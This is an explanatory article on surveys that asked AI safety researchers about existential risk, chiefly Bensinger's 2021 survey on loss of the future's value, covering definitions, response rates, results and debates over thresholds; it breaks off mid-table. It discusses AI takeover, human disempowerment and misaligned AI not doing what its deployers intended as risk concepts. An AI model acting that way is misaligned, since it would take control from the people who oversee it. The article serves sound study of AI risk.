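# Surveys that asked AI safety researchers whether the future will be worth drastically less than it could have been

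## What do "extinction", "takeover" and "loss of the future's value" each refer to?

Surveys of AI risk researchers ask people who study the long-term dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) how likely they think a very bad outcome is. The surveys ask about different outcomes, although readers often quote the results side by side as if they were estimates of one quantity. Some ask only whether humanity will die out (an extinction wording). Others ask whether humanity will either die out or permanently lose control of its future (an extinction-or-disempowerment wording). Others ask about "existential catastrophe", a term from philosophy for the destruction of humanity's long-term prospects. At least one survey asked whether the overall value of the future will be drastically less than it could have been (a value-loss wording).

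In August 2020, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett asked researchers in AI safety and governance for the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI. The median answer from 75 respondents was 10%. In May 2021, Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, put two questions about loss of the future's value to people at several of the same organisations and got medians of 20% and 30%. One of the people who ran the 2020 survey took "existential catastrophe" and Bensinger's phrase to have basically the same intended meaning. If so, similar groups of specialists, surveyed nine months apart, gave answers to the same question that differ by a factor of two or three. Differences in the respondents, answer format or date may explain some of that gap. The wording could also explain some of it if the two phrases cover different outcomes.

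A median is the middle answer when the answers are ordered from lowest to highest. A mean is the sum of the answers divided by their number. If five people answer 5%, 10%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the median is 10% and the mean is 27%. If the most worried person had said 30% instead of 90%, the median would still be 10%, but the mean would drop to 15%. Survey answers about AI risk tend to have this lopsided shape, with many people near the bottom of the scale, where there is little room to go lower, and a minority far up it. The 2020 survey had a mean of 23%, more than twice its median, and the means in Bensinger's 2021 value-loss survey were about 30% and 40%. The choice of average therefore affects how large the puzzle looks, since the medians of the 2020 result and the higher 2021 result differ threefold, while their means differ less than twofold.

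### Extinction, takeover and disempowerment

Extinction is the easiest of the terms to explain. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, recommend talking about "extinction risks" wherever that will do, because everyone understands the phrase. But Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that humanity will certainly die out eventually, if only because the universe will run down, so the worry must be about premature extinction. She also notes that *Homo sapiens* could evolve into another species, or give way to beings of its own making, without any disaster. She therefore refines the concept to the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life. If a survey question refers only to "human extinction", each respondent has to decide whether such successors count as human.

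Takeover means that AI systems gain control of the future against human wishes, whether or not people die. In an interview with Andy Fitch, the philosopher Toby Ord explained the concern using the example of chimpanzees, which are intelligent but live at the mercy of humans because of our mental rather than physical abilities. He said that if AI systems came to outperform people at almost every task, we would have to ask how humanity could stay in control of its future, and whether it had already ceded that control.

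Disempowerment means that humans lose control, which can happen without a takeover. For example, people might willingly hand decisions to AI systems, a few at a time, until they could no longer take them back. "Takeover" and "disempowerment" both describe who holds power, not how good life is afterwards. Misalignment is a possible cause of these outcomes, in which AI systems pursue something other than what the people deploying them intended.

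### Existential catastrophe

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who introduced the concept of existential risk in 2002, gave its most cited definition in a 2013 paper. He defined an existential risk as one that threatens the premature extinction of intelligent life originating on Earth or the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". An existential catastrophe is the event itself, and the risk is the chance that it happens.

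Bostrom sorted these outcomes into four classes, which he defined in terms of "technological maturity". By this he meant a state in which humanity has come close to the greatest feasible productivity and control over nature.

- Human extinction: humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity.
- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never gets there, for instance because civilisation collapses for good or progress levels off.
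- Flawed realization: humanity reaches technological maturity, but in such a way that it achieves only a small fraction of the value it could have achieved.
- Subsequent ruination: humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later ruins them permanently.

A question about existential catastrophe is much broader than one about extinction, because people could live on for a very long time in stagnation or in a flawed realization.

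In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) defines an existential catastrophe more briefly, as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He leaves the threshold vague but says that in any such catastrophe "the greater part of our potential is gone and very little remains". Bostrom's "drastic" is less definite, and readers have disagreed about whether losing, say, 40% of the possible value would qualify. For Ord, losing our potential means getting locked into a bad set of futures, which may be a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or an unrecoverable dystopia in which civilisation is intact but has little or no value. He gave Fitch two examples, a humanity reduced forever to foraging in a ruined environment and a "world in chains" under a global totalitarian regime.

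### Why the comparison is with what was possible

Bostrom and Ord measure a catastrophe against what the future could have been, whereas in everyday speech a catastrophe makes things worse than they are now. The value-loss wording follows Bostrom and Ord. Their baseline comes from longtermism, the view that people in the distant future matter as much as people alive today and that their interests should weigh heavily in present decisions. A decision is good or bad compared with its alternatives, and the present state of the world is not one of them. Ord gives the example of parents who choose not to educate their child. The child may never be worse off than on the day of the decision, yet the parents may have locked in a terrible outcome. Similarly, he would count a permanent freeze at today's level of civilisation as an existential catastrophe if humanity's potential greatly exceeds that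 level.

Longtermists generally think extinction would lose much of the future's value. According to the introduction to *The Precipice*, Earth will remain habitable for hundreds of millions more years, and humanity could have trillions of years and billions of worlds if people could reach further into the cosmos. Bostrom's 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste* argues that, on a utilitarian calculation, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth delaying space settlement by more than 10 million years, because galaxies last for billions of years and one percent of a billion years is 10 million.

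Not everyone accepts the premises. Greaves observes that premature extinction is most naturally seen as an enormous loss on a totalist view, which judges a state of affairs by the total lifetime welfare of everyone who ever lives. "Person-affecting" views hold that an outcome is bad only if it is bad for someone, and their implications for people who never come to exist are less clear. People who give far more weight to suffering than to happiness may not think an early end is bad at all. *Democratising Risk*, a critique of the field's methods, objects to treating the failure to realise potential value as an existential catastrophe. These disputes can affect survey answers. Someone who expected humanity to die out, but saw no great loss in the absence of future generations, could consistently give a high probability when asked about extinction and a low one when asked about the loss of the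 future's value.

### Four cases

Four simplified futures help distinguish the three terms. In the first, humanity dies out early and leaves no successors. In the second, AI systems permanently seize control but run the world much as people would have wanted on reflection. The third is a permanent human tyranny. In the fourth, people flourish on Earth for as long as it stays habitable but never settle anywhere else.

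| Future | Extinction | Extinction or disempowerment | Existential catastrophe | Loss of the future's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early extinction, no successors | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI in control, human values preserved | No | Yes | No | No |
| Permanent human tyranny | No | No, on a literal reading | Yes | Yes |
| Flourishing Earth, no expansion | No | No | Disputed | Yes, if value grows with scale |

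The agreement about extinction holds only if humanity has no successors. Greaves argues that if AI systems replaced humanity and created large numbers of beings with good lives, that need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, even if the AI systems felt nothing. A survey question about extinction would still cover this outcome. Extinction is also a takeover only if AI systems cause it by gaining control, so extinction from a pandemic or an asteroid, with no AI involved, would not count.

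Benevolent rule by AI is the clearest case of a takeover with little or no loss of value. Humanity has permanently lost control, so this outcome counts under a question about extinction or disempowerment. It doesn't count under a question about loss of value unless self-government is a large part of what makes a future worth having. Some people think it is, and they would fill in the table differently.

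Cotton-Barratt and Ord's example of tyranny is a regime that prevents any rebellion through mass surveillance and lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano stops agriculture for decades and the last people die. Bostrom's definition places the catastrophe when the regime took hold, because most of the damage was done then, whereas a definition that counted only extinction would place it at the eruption. Humans stayed in charge throughout, so there was no AI takeover. Whether humanity was disempowered is less certain, since a respondent might reasonably say that humanity has lost control of its future when a handful of people have all the control.

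A small change to this example exposes a further ambiguity. Suppose the regime leaves a slight chance of escape. The loss is then not strictly permanent, and Bostrom's definition gives no clear verdict. Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, meaning the value of each possible future weighted by its probability. Greaves makes this more exact by using extinction as a yardstick. Write V for the value of the future, C for the event in question and X for the immediate, painless extinction of humanity. C is an existential catastrophe if

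E(V) − E(V, given C) > α × [E(V) − E(V, given X)],

where E stands for expected value and α is a large fraction, which Greaves says might be 90% or 50%. ("Given" here means supposing that the event is brought about. Merely learning that a dictatorship is permanent is terrible news, but on the reading she prefers it is not a second catastrophe.)

Suppose humanity can expect a future worth 100 units, extinction and life under the regime are both worth 0, and the chance of escape is 1%. When the regime takes over, the expected value falls to 1 unit. That loss of 99 units is large enough to count as a catastrophe at either value of α. If humanity does escape, the future may then go about as well as it could have gone. On the expected-value definition, a catastrophe still occurred, followed by what Cotton-Barratt and Ord call a "eucatastrophe", a sudden large gain in expected value. But a value-loss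 wording concerns how the future actually turns out, and in this case there was no drastic loss.

People disagree most about the flourishing Earth. If value grows in proportion to the number of inhabited worlds and how long they last, hundreds of millions of years on one planet are worth less than a trillionth as much as trillions of years on billions of planets. By that measure, staying on an Earth free of poverty and disease would still lose nearly all the value the future could have had. Someone who cares mainly about how well people live, rather than how many there are, would see little or no loss.

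Even people who accept the arithmetic may hesitate to call the outcome a catastrophe, because nothing happened. Cotton-Barratt and Ord note that Bostrom's definition compares us with the best future we could reach, so failing to achieve a eucatastrophe counts as a catastrophe. They add that people think more naturally about events than about non-events. Greaves suggests that one might regard the settlement of space as a eucatastrophe without regarding the failure ever to settle it as a catastrophe. A question about lost value doesn't require an event. It covers slow drift and missed opportunities as well as disasters, which gives respondents one reason to answer it with a higher number than a question containing the word "catastrophe".

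Logic alone does not determine whether a loss of the future's value should get a higher probability than extinction or disempowerment. Benevolent AI rule counts as disempowerment but not as a loss of value, while the tyranny and, on some views, the flourishing Earth count only as losses of value. A respondent who thinks a takeover would probably go well for everyone should therefore give the higher probability to extinction or disempowerment, and one who mostly fears human misrule or a stunted civilisation should give it to the loss of value. The 2021 questions complicate the comparison further because they covered only losses caused by particular failures in AI safety.

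## What did the 2021 survey ask AI risk researchers, and what did they answer?

The 2021 value-loss survey grew out of an argument about what AI safety researchers believed. In September 2017, after corresponding privately with researchers, Rob Bensinger wrote down a prediction about five organisations: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he later ran the survey, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, and the AI companies OpenAI and DeepMind. He predicted that at least 80% of their safety researchers would see a more than 10% chance that the field would fail to solve one or more technical safety problems, causing a "permanent and drastic reduction in the amount of value in our future".

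Bensinger brought the prediction up again in April 2021, in a dispute over a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (Carlsmith, 2021) put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070 from misaligned, power-seeking AI at about 5%. Bensinger replied on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people concerned about AI risk write, that being about 95% sure no such disaster would happen seemed far too confident. He also thought writers in this community tended to publish low numbers because high ones sound alarmist. His examples included 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, which had put the risk of a severe catastrophe from machine intelligence within 100 years at between 1% and 10%. If his prediction was right, most specialists would give a figure above 10%, although his prediction had no time limit.

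Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, doubted the prediction and asked whether Bensinger wanted to bet on it. Carlsmith also doubted it, at least for researchers outside MIRI, because it didn't match what he had heard from the specialists he consulted. Bensinger and Shah continued the discussion by email. The first recipients got the survey on 3 May, five days after Carlsmith posted his draft.

### The two questions

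Bensinger considered asking about "existential risk" and leaving the term undefined. He decided against it because some people take the term to mean extinction, and others take it to mean losing everything humanity could ever have reached. He therefore described the outcome in words that partly follow Bostrom's definition. In Bensinger (2021), *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*, both questions ask for the probability of a future whose overall value is "drastically less than it could have been". They differ in the cause of the loss:

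- Q1 concerns a loss that results from "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research".
- Q2 concerns a loss that results from "AI systems not doing/optimizing what the people deploying them wanted/intended".

The form did not specify a date by which the loss had to happen, or what share of possible value had to be lost for the future to count as "drastically" worse. Respondents could enter any probability or odds.

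Everyone who opened the survey form could see its title, "Existential risk from AI". Bensinger expected the title to help people understand the value-loss wording. But it also meant that respondents who already had an estimate for existential catastrophe could have entered that number, so the survey was not a clean test of the wording. One respondent reported doing something close to this, matching the questions to estimates they had been thinking about for years.

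Paul Christiano, Evan Hubinger, Rohin Shah and Carl Shulman, who had all worked on AI risk, gave Bensinger feedback on the phrasing. He had planned to ask only Q1 until Shulman proposed something like Q2. Shah suggested including Open Philanthropy, along with researchers who work on strategy and forecasting. Bensinger didn't take all of the advice, and he wrote that each adviser's ideal survey would have looked different. Shah had been ready to bet against the prediction, so at least one person who commented on the phrasing expected low answers.

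Three notes accompanied the questions. Note A defined technical AI safety research as good work on how to get highly capable AI systems to produce outcomes that are reliably beneficial in the long term.

Under Note B, respondents to Q1 were to compare our future with that of a world as similar as possible to ours, except that its civilisation made a huge effort on technical safety. As an example, Bensinger suggested imagining that people could run human minds as software (whole-brain emulation). Ten thousand excellent, well-coordinated researchers could then work on the problem for 200 subjective years, well before anyone built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across intellectual work. Bensinger did not want respondents to compare our future with one in which God handed humanity a perfect program.

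Note C explained why the survey asked two questions. Someone who thinks misaligned AI would remain a serious danger even after those two million researcher-years should give a lower answer to Q1 than to Q2, because more research would have prevented only some of the losses.

The form also had optional boxes for comments and the respondent's affiliation, and two tick boxes, one for people who had done a lot of technical safety research and one for people who had done a lot of work on AI governance or strategy. Respondents who left comments had interpreted both "drastically less" and the intended comparison in different ways.

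### Who received it and who replied

Bensinger sent the survey directly to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI, most of whom Beth Barnes of OpenAI had suggested. He also asked a representative at each of OpenAI, FHI, DeepMind, CHAI and Open Philanthropy to forward it to everyone there who researched long-term AI topics or had done a lot of such work in the past. The survey ran from 3 to 26 May, although some people didn't receive it until the 17th.

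About 117 people received the survey and 44 replied, a response rate of about 38%. The number of recipients is a rough estimate. CHAI's representative counted them from memory. FHI's representative included a fairly large group, and thought five to eight of them might not qualify. At OpenAI, Barnes posted the survey in a Slack channel with 85 members, asked only those who fitted the description to answer, and guessed how many that was. The response rate would be 33% if 135 people received the survey and 44% if 100 did, so even at the higher rate, most of the people Bensinger wanted to hear from did not answer.

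Bensinger warned that people's views might have affected whether they replied. He also thought respondents who had followed the forum dispute might have anchored on its numbers, or wanted to please a survey author they knew was worried about AI. He checked whether the response rate depended on when people received the survey. Counting only replies that named an affiliation, it was between 28% and 30% for early, middle and late recipients. This doesn't show how the roughly 73 people who didn't reply would have answered.

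Of the 44 respondents, 27 named an affiliation. Ten were from FHI, six from OpenAI, five from MIRI, four from Open Philanthropy and two from CHAI or UC Berkeley. Nobody named DeepMind, one of the five organisations in the original prediction, so no answers can be attributed to its staff. Twenty-six people ticked only the box for technical research, ten ticked only the one for governance and strategy, two ticked both and six ticked neither.

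### The answers

Bensinger published the individual answers without names and in shuffled order, so anyone can recalculate the averages. One respondent gave ranges (10% to 50% for Q1 and 10% to 90% for Q2), and the averages below exclude that person's answers.

| Respondents | Number | Q1 mean | Q1 median | Q2 mean | Q2 median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 44 | 30% | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| Named MIRI | 5 | 70% | 80% | 80% | 70% |
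| Named another organisation | 22 | 19% | 12.5% | 28% | 26% |
| OpenAI only (also in the row above) | 6 | 13% | 12.5% | 21% | 26% |
| Named no affiliation | 17 | 33% | 20% | 45% | 35% |
| Technical research only | 26 | 34% | 22.5% | 42% | 35% |
| Governance or strategy only | 10 | 19% | 12% | 32% | 16.5% |

(Bensinger gave 10% as the Q1 median for people who named an organisation other than MIRI. The middle two of those 22 answers are 10% and 15%, so by the usual method the median is 12.5%.)

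Respondents disagreed widely, with answers to Q2 ranging from 2% to 98%. Seventeen people answered 22% or less, eighteen answered 50% or more, and only eight were in between. Because so few answers were near the median of 30%, a few more replies could have moved it a long way. If eight more people had replied, all with answers of 50% or more, the median would have been 50%. If eleven more had replied, all with answers of 20% or less, it would have dropped to about 21%. Some 73 people did not reply, so neither case is far-fetched.

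Most respondents gave Q2 the higher number, as anticipated in Note C. Of the 43 people who gave single figures, 29 thought a loss from AI systems not doing what their deployers intended was more likely than a loss from too little technical research. Nine gave the same answer to both questions, and five thought a loss from too little research was more likely.

The MIRI respondents stand out for their pessimism. MIRI is a research organisation founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on AI risk, and its researchers have worked on technical problems of AI alignment. *Why AI risk might be solved without additional intervention from longtermists* offers one possible reason for the respondents' pessimism: MIRI has a stricter standard for a solution. Christiano thinks it is enough to leave the next generation of AI systems in at least as good a position as we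 are in now, but MIRI also wants assurance that AI systems will build their own successors well. People with a stricter standard will expect failure more often. The MIRI respondents may also be right about the danger, but the survey can't settle that.

Leaving out the five respondents who named MIRI as their affiliation has a limited effect on the overall result. The means fall to about 25% for Q1 and 35% for Q2, and the Q1 median falls from 20% to 15%, while the Q2 median stays at 30%. MIRI staff also don't seem to have been much more likely than others to reply, since they made up about 15% of the people who received the survey and 19% of the respondents who named an affiliation. However, 17 respondents named no affiliation, and up to 12 of them could have been from MIRI, so its real influence on the averages may have been larger. This matters because those 17 gave higher answers than the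 respondents who named an organisation other than MIRI.

Technical researchers tended to be more worried than strategy researchers, and the people who named MIRI account for only part of the difference. Four of the 26 people in the technical row had named MIRI. Without them, the row's medians are 20% and 30%, still above the strategy researchers' 12% and 16.5%. I would not rely on the difference, because the strategy row has only ten people.

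These figures describe what 44 people thought in May 2021, a year and a half before OpenAI released ChatGPT. FHI, which supplied more of the named respondents than any other organisation, closed in 2024. Bensinger told a reader that the survey was a one-off. It doesn't show what AI safety researchers think now or how their views have changed since.

### The predictions

Bensinger tested his 2017 prediction on Q1, which he considered reasonably close to the original claim. He looked only at respondents who had named one of the five organisations and ticked at least one of the two research boxes. Of those 19 people, 11 (58%) gave a probability above 10%, well short of the 80% he had predicted. Of the 15 who had done technical research, 10 (67%) did. He thought the shortfall partly reflected changes in the field since 2017, but also wrote that it cast some doubt on the original claim and that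 he should have hedged more when he repeated it.

The result depends heavily on whether answers of exactly 10% count. Five of the eight people who fell short had given that answer. If he had predicted "at least 10%" instead of "more than 10%", the count would have been 16 out of 19 (84%), and the prediction would have held. People like round numbers, so 10% was an unlucky choice of threshold. On Q2, 15 of the same 19 people (79%) answered above 10%.

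The answers support Carlsmith's doubts about researchers outside MIRI. All five MIRI respondents gave Q1 more than 10%, but only six of the other fourteen did.

On 28 May, Bensinger posted *Predict responses to the "existential risk from AI" survey*, which described the method but withheld the results so that readers could forecast them. One reader forecast a mean of 14% and a median of 6% for Q1, and gave 4% as his own answer. He guessed that MIRI staff would make up about a quarter of the respondents and average 40%, while people elsewhere would average 7%, with a median of 5%. The actual averages were much higher for both groups: 70% for respondents who named MIRI and 19% for those who named another organisation.

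Another reader forecast a Q1 median of 10% and a mean of 18%. His own answer to Q1 was 20%, the same as the survey median, and he later couldn't remember why he had expected others to be less worried than he was. A third reader guessed an average of around 20% for both questions and said he would be surprised by anything under 10% or over 60%. Both actual means were within that range but higher than his guess.

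Bensinger expected too many researchers above 10%, while these readers expected averages that were too low. Both errors were possible because ten people gave Q1 exactly 10%, so they didn't count toward Bensinger's prediction, and eleven gave it 50% or more, which pulled the mean far above the readers' guesses.

### How later writers quoted the figures

Posts and comments on the Effective Altruism Forum and the related forum LessWrong kept linking to the survey until at least August 2025. Some only mention that it exists. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of 17 interviews with AI safety experts, mentions it as similar work. Writers who quote the numbers don't always include the wording of the questions.

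PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI, correctly reports the medians of 20% and 30% on its page *Polls and surveys*. The page also includes the two causes, too little technical research and AI systems failing to do what their deployers intended, and warns that the answers varied hugely. It calls the outcome "x-risk", short for existential risk, a term Bensinger used in his own title, but it doesn't mention that respondents were asked about the value of the future. Readers may therefore assume that "x-risk" means extinction, the confusion Bensinger had tried to avoid.

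The same group departs further from the original in *List of p(doom) values*. "P(doom)" is informal shorthand for someone's probability that AI will lead to disaster, and the group defines it there as the probability of very bad outcomes such as human extinction. Alongside named individuals and comparisons such as Russian roulette, the page has an entry for AI safety researchers, with a figure described as the mean from 44 of them in 2021. The entry omits the value-loss wording and the difference between Q1 and Q2. It also uses the mean, which makes the researchers look more worried than the medians on the group's other page do. The list includes a caution that people define p(doom) differently, but no explanation of how the definition differs in this case.

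Bensinger himself kept the wording when he cited the survey in April 2023. He quoted the outcome and cause from Q2 and reported that 91% of researchers on long-term AI topics at a list of organisations had given it a double-digit probability. That figure is correct for the people who replied, since 40 of the 44 gave 10% or more (counting one who answered with a range starting at 10%), but he applied it to everyone doing such research at those organisations. His list also included DeepMind, which no respondent had named. A reader objected that he had cited the result without a caveat about who gets surveyed, and compared this to using a poll of specialists in the philosophy of religion, most of whom are theists, as evidence that most philosophers believe in God.

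## Did a good future that falls far short of the best count as a loss?

Bensinger did not specify whether a very good future could count as "drastically less than it could have been". One respondent, who answered 20% to both questions, called the phrase confusing for this reason. It might describe a great future, far better than the present, that could have been drastically better still, or it might describe a future in which we destroy the world or one whose value is well below zero. The respondent would have given a higher number if great but improvable futures counted, and a lower one if only disasters did. Unable to tell which Bensinger meant, they chose a number roughly in between.

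So 20% was not this person's probability on either reading. Both readings count disasters, but the broad one also counts great but improvable futures, so the probability of disaster alone was below 20% and the broad probability was above it. If the respondent took the midpoint, the two could have been 15% and 25%, or 2% and 38%. In that case the broad probability could not have been above 40%, because the narrow one could not be below zero. Nobody can recover the two probabilities from the answer, and the survey averages combine it with answers from people who may have had only one reading in mind.

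The same respondent also thought that a world that made a tremendous effort on technical AI safety would probably put far more work into governance and ethics too, and wasn't sure how to allow for that. This doubt is about which world to compare the future with, and is separate from the first doubt about how far short of that world a future has to fall to count as a loss.

### Three other kinds of loss

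A respondent who answered 15% to Q1 and 50% to Q2 said the 50% included an unusual kind of failure. Human preferences may be incoherent, and what people end up wanting may depend heavily on the path their thinking takes. In that case, the respondent suggested, there may never have been a robustly good outcome for AI systems to aim at. An AI system could only shape people's preferences into something arbitrary and then satisfy them. The same people would have disliked the result if they had reflected, or enhanced their minds, along a slightly different path.

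The respondent's answer to Q2 was higher because they counted such futures, but they didn't say what it would have been otherwise, so the size of the effect is unknown. They also doubted that this was a central example of lost value. If no robustly good outcome was ever available, it's hard to say that the future is worse than it could have been, though people who had developed differently would think so. Such futures may explain some of the gap between the respondent's two answers. They would count toward Q2 but not Q1, because more safety research could not have secured an outcome that was never available.

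Philosophers have discussed similar futures in which people are content. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* (Aird, 2020) collects Ord's examples of a "desired dystopia", a terrible future that people choose. They include a world that never recognises some serious form of injustice, and one in which humanity deliberately replaces itself with machines that cannot feel anything, without realising how much less valuable the machines are. In Ord's examples people could have had a better future and missed it, so the loss is easier to identify than in the respondent's scenario.

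Another respondent answered 10% to Q1 and 50% to Q2, but put Q2 at about 15% on what they considered its most plausible narrow reading. Their argument for the higher figure has three steps:

- Humanity may need very advanced AI to reach a future close to the best possible one.
- Advanced AI may get us there only if it broadly optimises for what we want.
- So whenever we miss those futures, it may be true, in a rather empty sense, that AI systems did not do what people wanted.

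This covers futures in which nobody ever builds sufficiently advanced AI. Someone might object that Q2 presupposes AI systems of some kind. The respondent replied that weaker systems might also fail to do what people want, simply because they weren't capable enough, and that calling this misalignment would be misleading.

The broad reading more than tripled this person's answer, but the 35-point difference combines two questions. One is whether a decent future without advanced AI falls short by enough to count as a loss. The other is whether AI systems can cause a loss by not existing, or by not being good enough. A respondent could count a modest but pleasant future as a drastic loss without attributing that loss to AI.

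On the first issue, Aird distinguishes destroying humanity's potential from keeping it but never using it well, and he calls only the destruction an "existential catastrophe". If people could always have built advanced AI safely but never did, they would have kept their potential, so Aird would not call the outcome an existential catastrophe. A survey question about lost value would not exclude that outcome for that reason.

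The most pessimistic of these four respondents answered 98% to Q1 and 96% to Q2. Their answer to Q2 was slightly lower because they saw a remote chance that people would deliberately salvage a small amount of value, still orders of magnitude less than full alignment would have achieved. That future would count toward Q1, because enough technical research could have achieved far more, but not toward Q2, because the AI systems would have done what their deployers intended.

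This respondent also gave a restated figure, for a different reason. They thought there was a large chance that the people deploying AI would not care about the danger. They still counted the resulting deaths as unintended, because even careless deployers would, at the back of their minds, have expected something better than instant death. If such deaths didn't count as unintended, their answer to Q2 would be about 85%. The 11-point drop is entirely about what deployers intend, not about futures that are good but fall short.

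A future "orders of magnitude" less valuable than the best possible one is a drastic loss on anyone's definition, since even two orders of magnitude mean losing 99% of the possible value. It might still be a good place to live, for example if civilization flourishes on Earth but never expands beyond it.

### How common was this reasoning?

In *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*, Bensinger printed 19 comments, after cutting general remarks about uncertainty. The four that used partial-loss reasoning don't show how common it was among the 44 respondents. Comments were optional, and respondents would have had no reason to mention their view if they took it for granted, whether they thought a good but disappointing future counted as a loss or that only a disaster did.

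The comments also come disproportionately from pessimists, as Bensinger noticed. He printed comments from 13 of the 18 people who answered 50% or more to Q2, but from only six of the 25 who gave a single lower figure. He didn't know why. People with high numbers may have felt more need to explain themselves, or they may have thought about more ways things could go wrong.

Judging by their comments, these respondents raised the Q2 mean by a few percentage points at most. If the respondent who reached 50% partly by counting empty cases had given the narrow figure of 15% instead, the mean would have fallen by about 0.8 points (35 points spread over 43 answers). If the respondent who split the difference and the one who worried about arbitrary preferences had also both answered zero, which is unrealistic, the mean would have fallen by about 2.4 points in total. The Q2 mean of about 40% was 17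 points above the mean in the 2020 survey on existential catastrophe. If partial losses explain much of that gap, other respondents must have counted them without mentioning it.

A respondent to the 2020 survey argued in a comment under the results that questions about falling short of humanity's maximum potential should get especially high probabilities, because people are unlikely to arrange things perfectly and small differences in the arrangements could have huge effects on the future. The respondent also suspected that researchers disagreed about this more than they realised, partly because they had different values.

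Bensinger answered that he had deliberately avoided asking about anything less than the maximum, and that others had helped him with the phrasing. He did not think losing one galaxy was an existential catastrophe, because a galaxy, though enormously important in absolute terms, is such a small part of what humanity could reach. But he thought losing 10% of all reachable galaxies would clearly be one. That figure was much lower than some readers expected, and it led to a long exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum.

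### How much loss is "drastic"?

Linch Zhang, a participant in the forum discussion who was not one of the researchers Bensinger wanted to survey, had reread the question several times and still could not tell whether "drastically less" was relative or absolute. On a relative reading, a future 99.9% as good as it could have been is still very good, so it would not count as worth drastically less. On an absolute reading, the missing 0.1% might matter enormously, since 0.1% of a future with a billion inhabited worlds is a million worlds.

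Bensinger said he had written "overall value" because he meant a large relative change. On an absolute reading, he argued, almost anything that delays settling the universe by a day would be a drastic loss. The galaxies are moving away from us, and as he understood it, each day's delay puts hundreds of thousands of stars out of reach. He thought the idea of existential risk was useful because it directs attention to things that threaten a large fraction of the future's value.

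He added that no respondent, and nobody who had looked at his drafts, had expressed confusion about this, though he accepted that someone could misunderstand without commenting. That is true of whether the loss was relative or absolute, but the respondent who answered 20% to both questions had called the same phrase "confusing". Reading the loss as relative doesn't resolve their difficulty, because a great future could still be only half as good as it might have been.

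Zhang then asked how large a relative change had to be to count as drastic, since some longtermists might regard a future with 90% of the possible value as a success, and some respondents might have understood "drastically" as a loss of more than 30% or 50%. Bensinger agreed that a future with 90% of the value would be a win, because humanity would have got past some of the risks that now look most threatening, but he would also call it an existential catastrophe. He took Bostrom's early phrase about events that "drastically curtail" humanity's potential to cover a loss of 10%. He wrote that a loss of 0.1% would be very bad but not quite an existential risk.

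Zhang then went back to Bostrom's paper on astronomical waste and found no clear boundary. "Drastically curtail" seemed more like poetic language than a definition. The paper equates one percentage point of existential risk with a delay of 10 million years, which implies a lower limit of sorts. At that rate, a delay of a century, the longest Zhang allowed for, corresponds to one hundred-thousandth of a percentage point, or one ten-millionth of the future's value. If a delay like that is not an existential catastrophe, the loss threshold must be above one ten-millionth. That leaves plenty of room for disagreement, since 0.1% and 90% are both far above this limit.

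Michael Aird argued that the usual threshold was much higher than Bensinger's. He guessed that most people took "drastically" to mean that the vast majority of humanity's potential is gone, leaving perhaps 10% or less of the future's expected value. He cited Ord's remark that "very little remains". A catastrophe under Bensinger's definition could leave nine times as much value as one under Aird's. Aird had already proposed calling smaller lasting losses "non-existential trajectory changes", and had pointed out that "non-existential" doesn't mean unimportant. He thought it was an open question whether people should work hardest to prevent near-total losses or smaller ones.

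Bensinger accepted that his definition was unusual. He wrote that it was perhaps just as well that he had left it out of the survey, since respondents were then likely to have used a definition closer to Ord's. He also looked up Bostrom's four classes of existential risk and noticed that even a "flawed realization" keeps only a small fraction of the possible value. He concluded that Bostrom's view was similar to Ord's.

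He still preferred his own definition, and found it odd to say that losing 40% of the future's value was not an existential catastrophe. In his experience, it was more often useful to distinguish a 40% loss from a 0.4% loss than a 90% loss from a 40% loss. He did see an important difference between a disaster that killed 40% of humanity and one that killed 90%, because the second seemed much more likely to lead to extinction or permanent collapse. But he knew of no similar jump between losing 40% and losing 90% of the future's value.

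He suggested "hyperastronomical catastrophe" as a name for anything that would reduce the future's value by 5% or more. Aird was reluctant to add a term for losses between 5% and 90%, since people would then want terms for other ranges. He thought "trajectory change" would be enough, as long as people also mentioned roughly how large a loss they meant.

Greaves defends a vague threshold, arguing that the concept of existential catastrophe is itself vague and that a definition should reflect this. Her defence works well for a definition, but less well for a survey question. Philosophers can find out that they are using different thresholds and carry on, but a survey averages the answers of respondents with different thresholds as if they had all answered the same question.

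### What the threshold does to an answer

A little notation makes it possible to measure the effect. Let L be the fraction of possible value that the future loses:

L = (V<sub>comparison</sub> − V<sub>actual</sub>) ÷ (V<sub>comparison</sub> − V<sub>extinction</sub>)

Here V<sub>comparison</sub> is the value of the comparison world, V<sub>actual</sub> is the value of the future we get, and V<sub>extinction</sub> is the value of a future in which humanity dies out immediately and painlessly. If these values are 100, 40 and 0, L is 60%. The formula measures value relative to extinction, as Greaves does, so nobody has to decide where zero lies on the scale. It assumes that the comparison world is better than extinction. If the future we get is worse than extinction, L is above 100%.

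If L is the fraction of value lost and t is the loss threshold, someone answering a question worded in terms of value loss gives P(L > t), the probability that the loss exceeds the threshold. The expected fraction of value lost, E[L], is a different quantity, the sum of each possible loss times its probability.

Consider two invented researchers, and assume that every loss they expect has the cause named in the question. Researcher A thinks there is a 20% chance that AI goes wrong and destroys 98% of the future's value. Otherwise nothing is lost. Researcher B expects a wider range of results:

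- a 10% chance of losing everything
- a 10% chance of losing 60%
- a 30% chance of losing 20%
- a 50% chance of losing 2%

| Question | Researcher A | Researcher B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of losing more than 1% | 20% | 100% |
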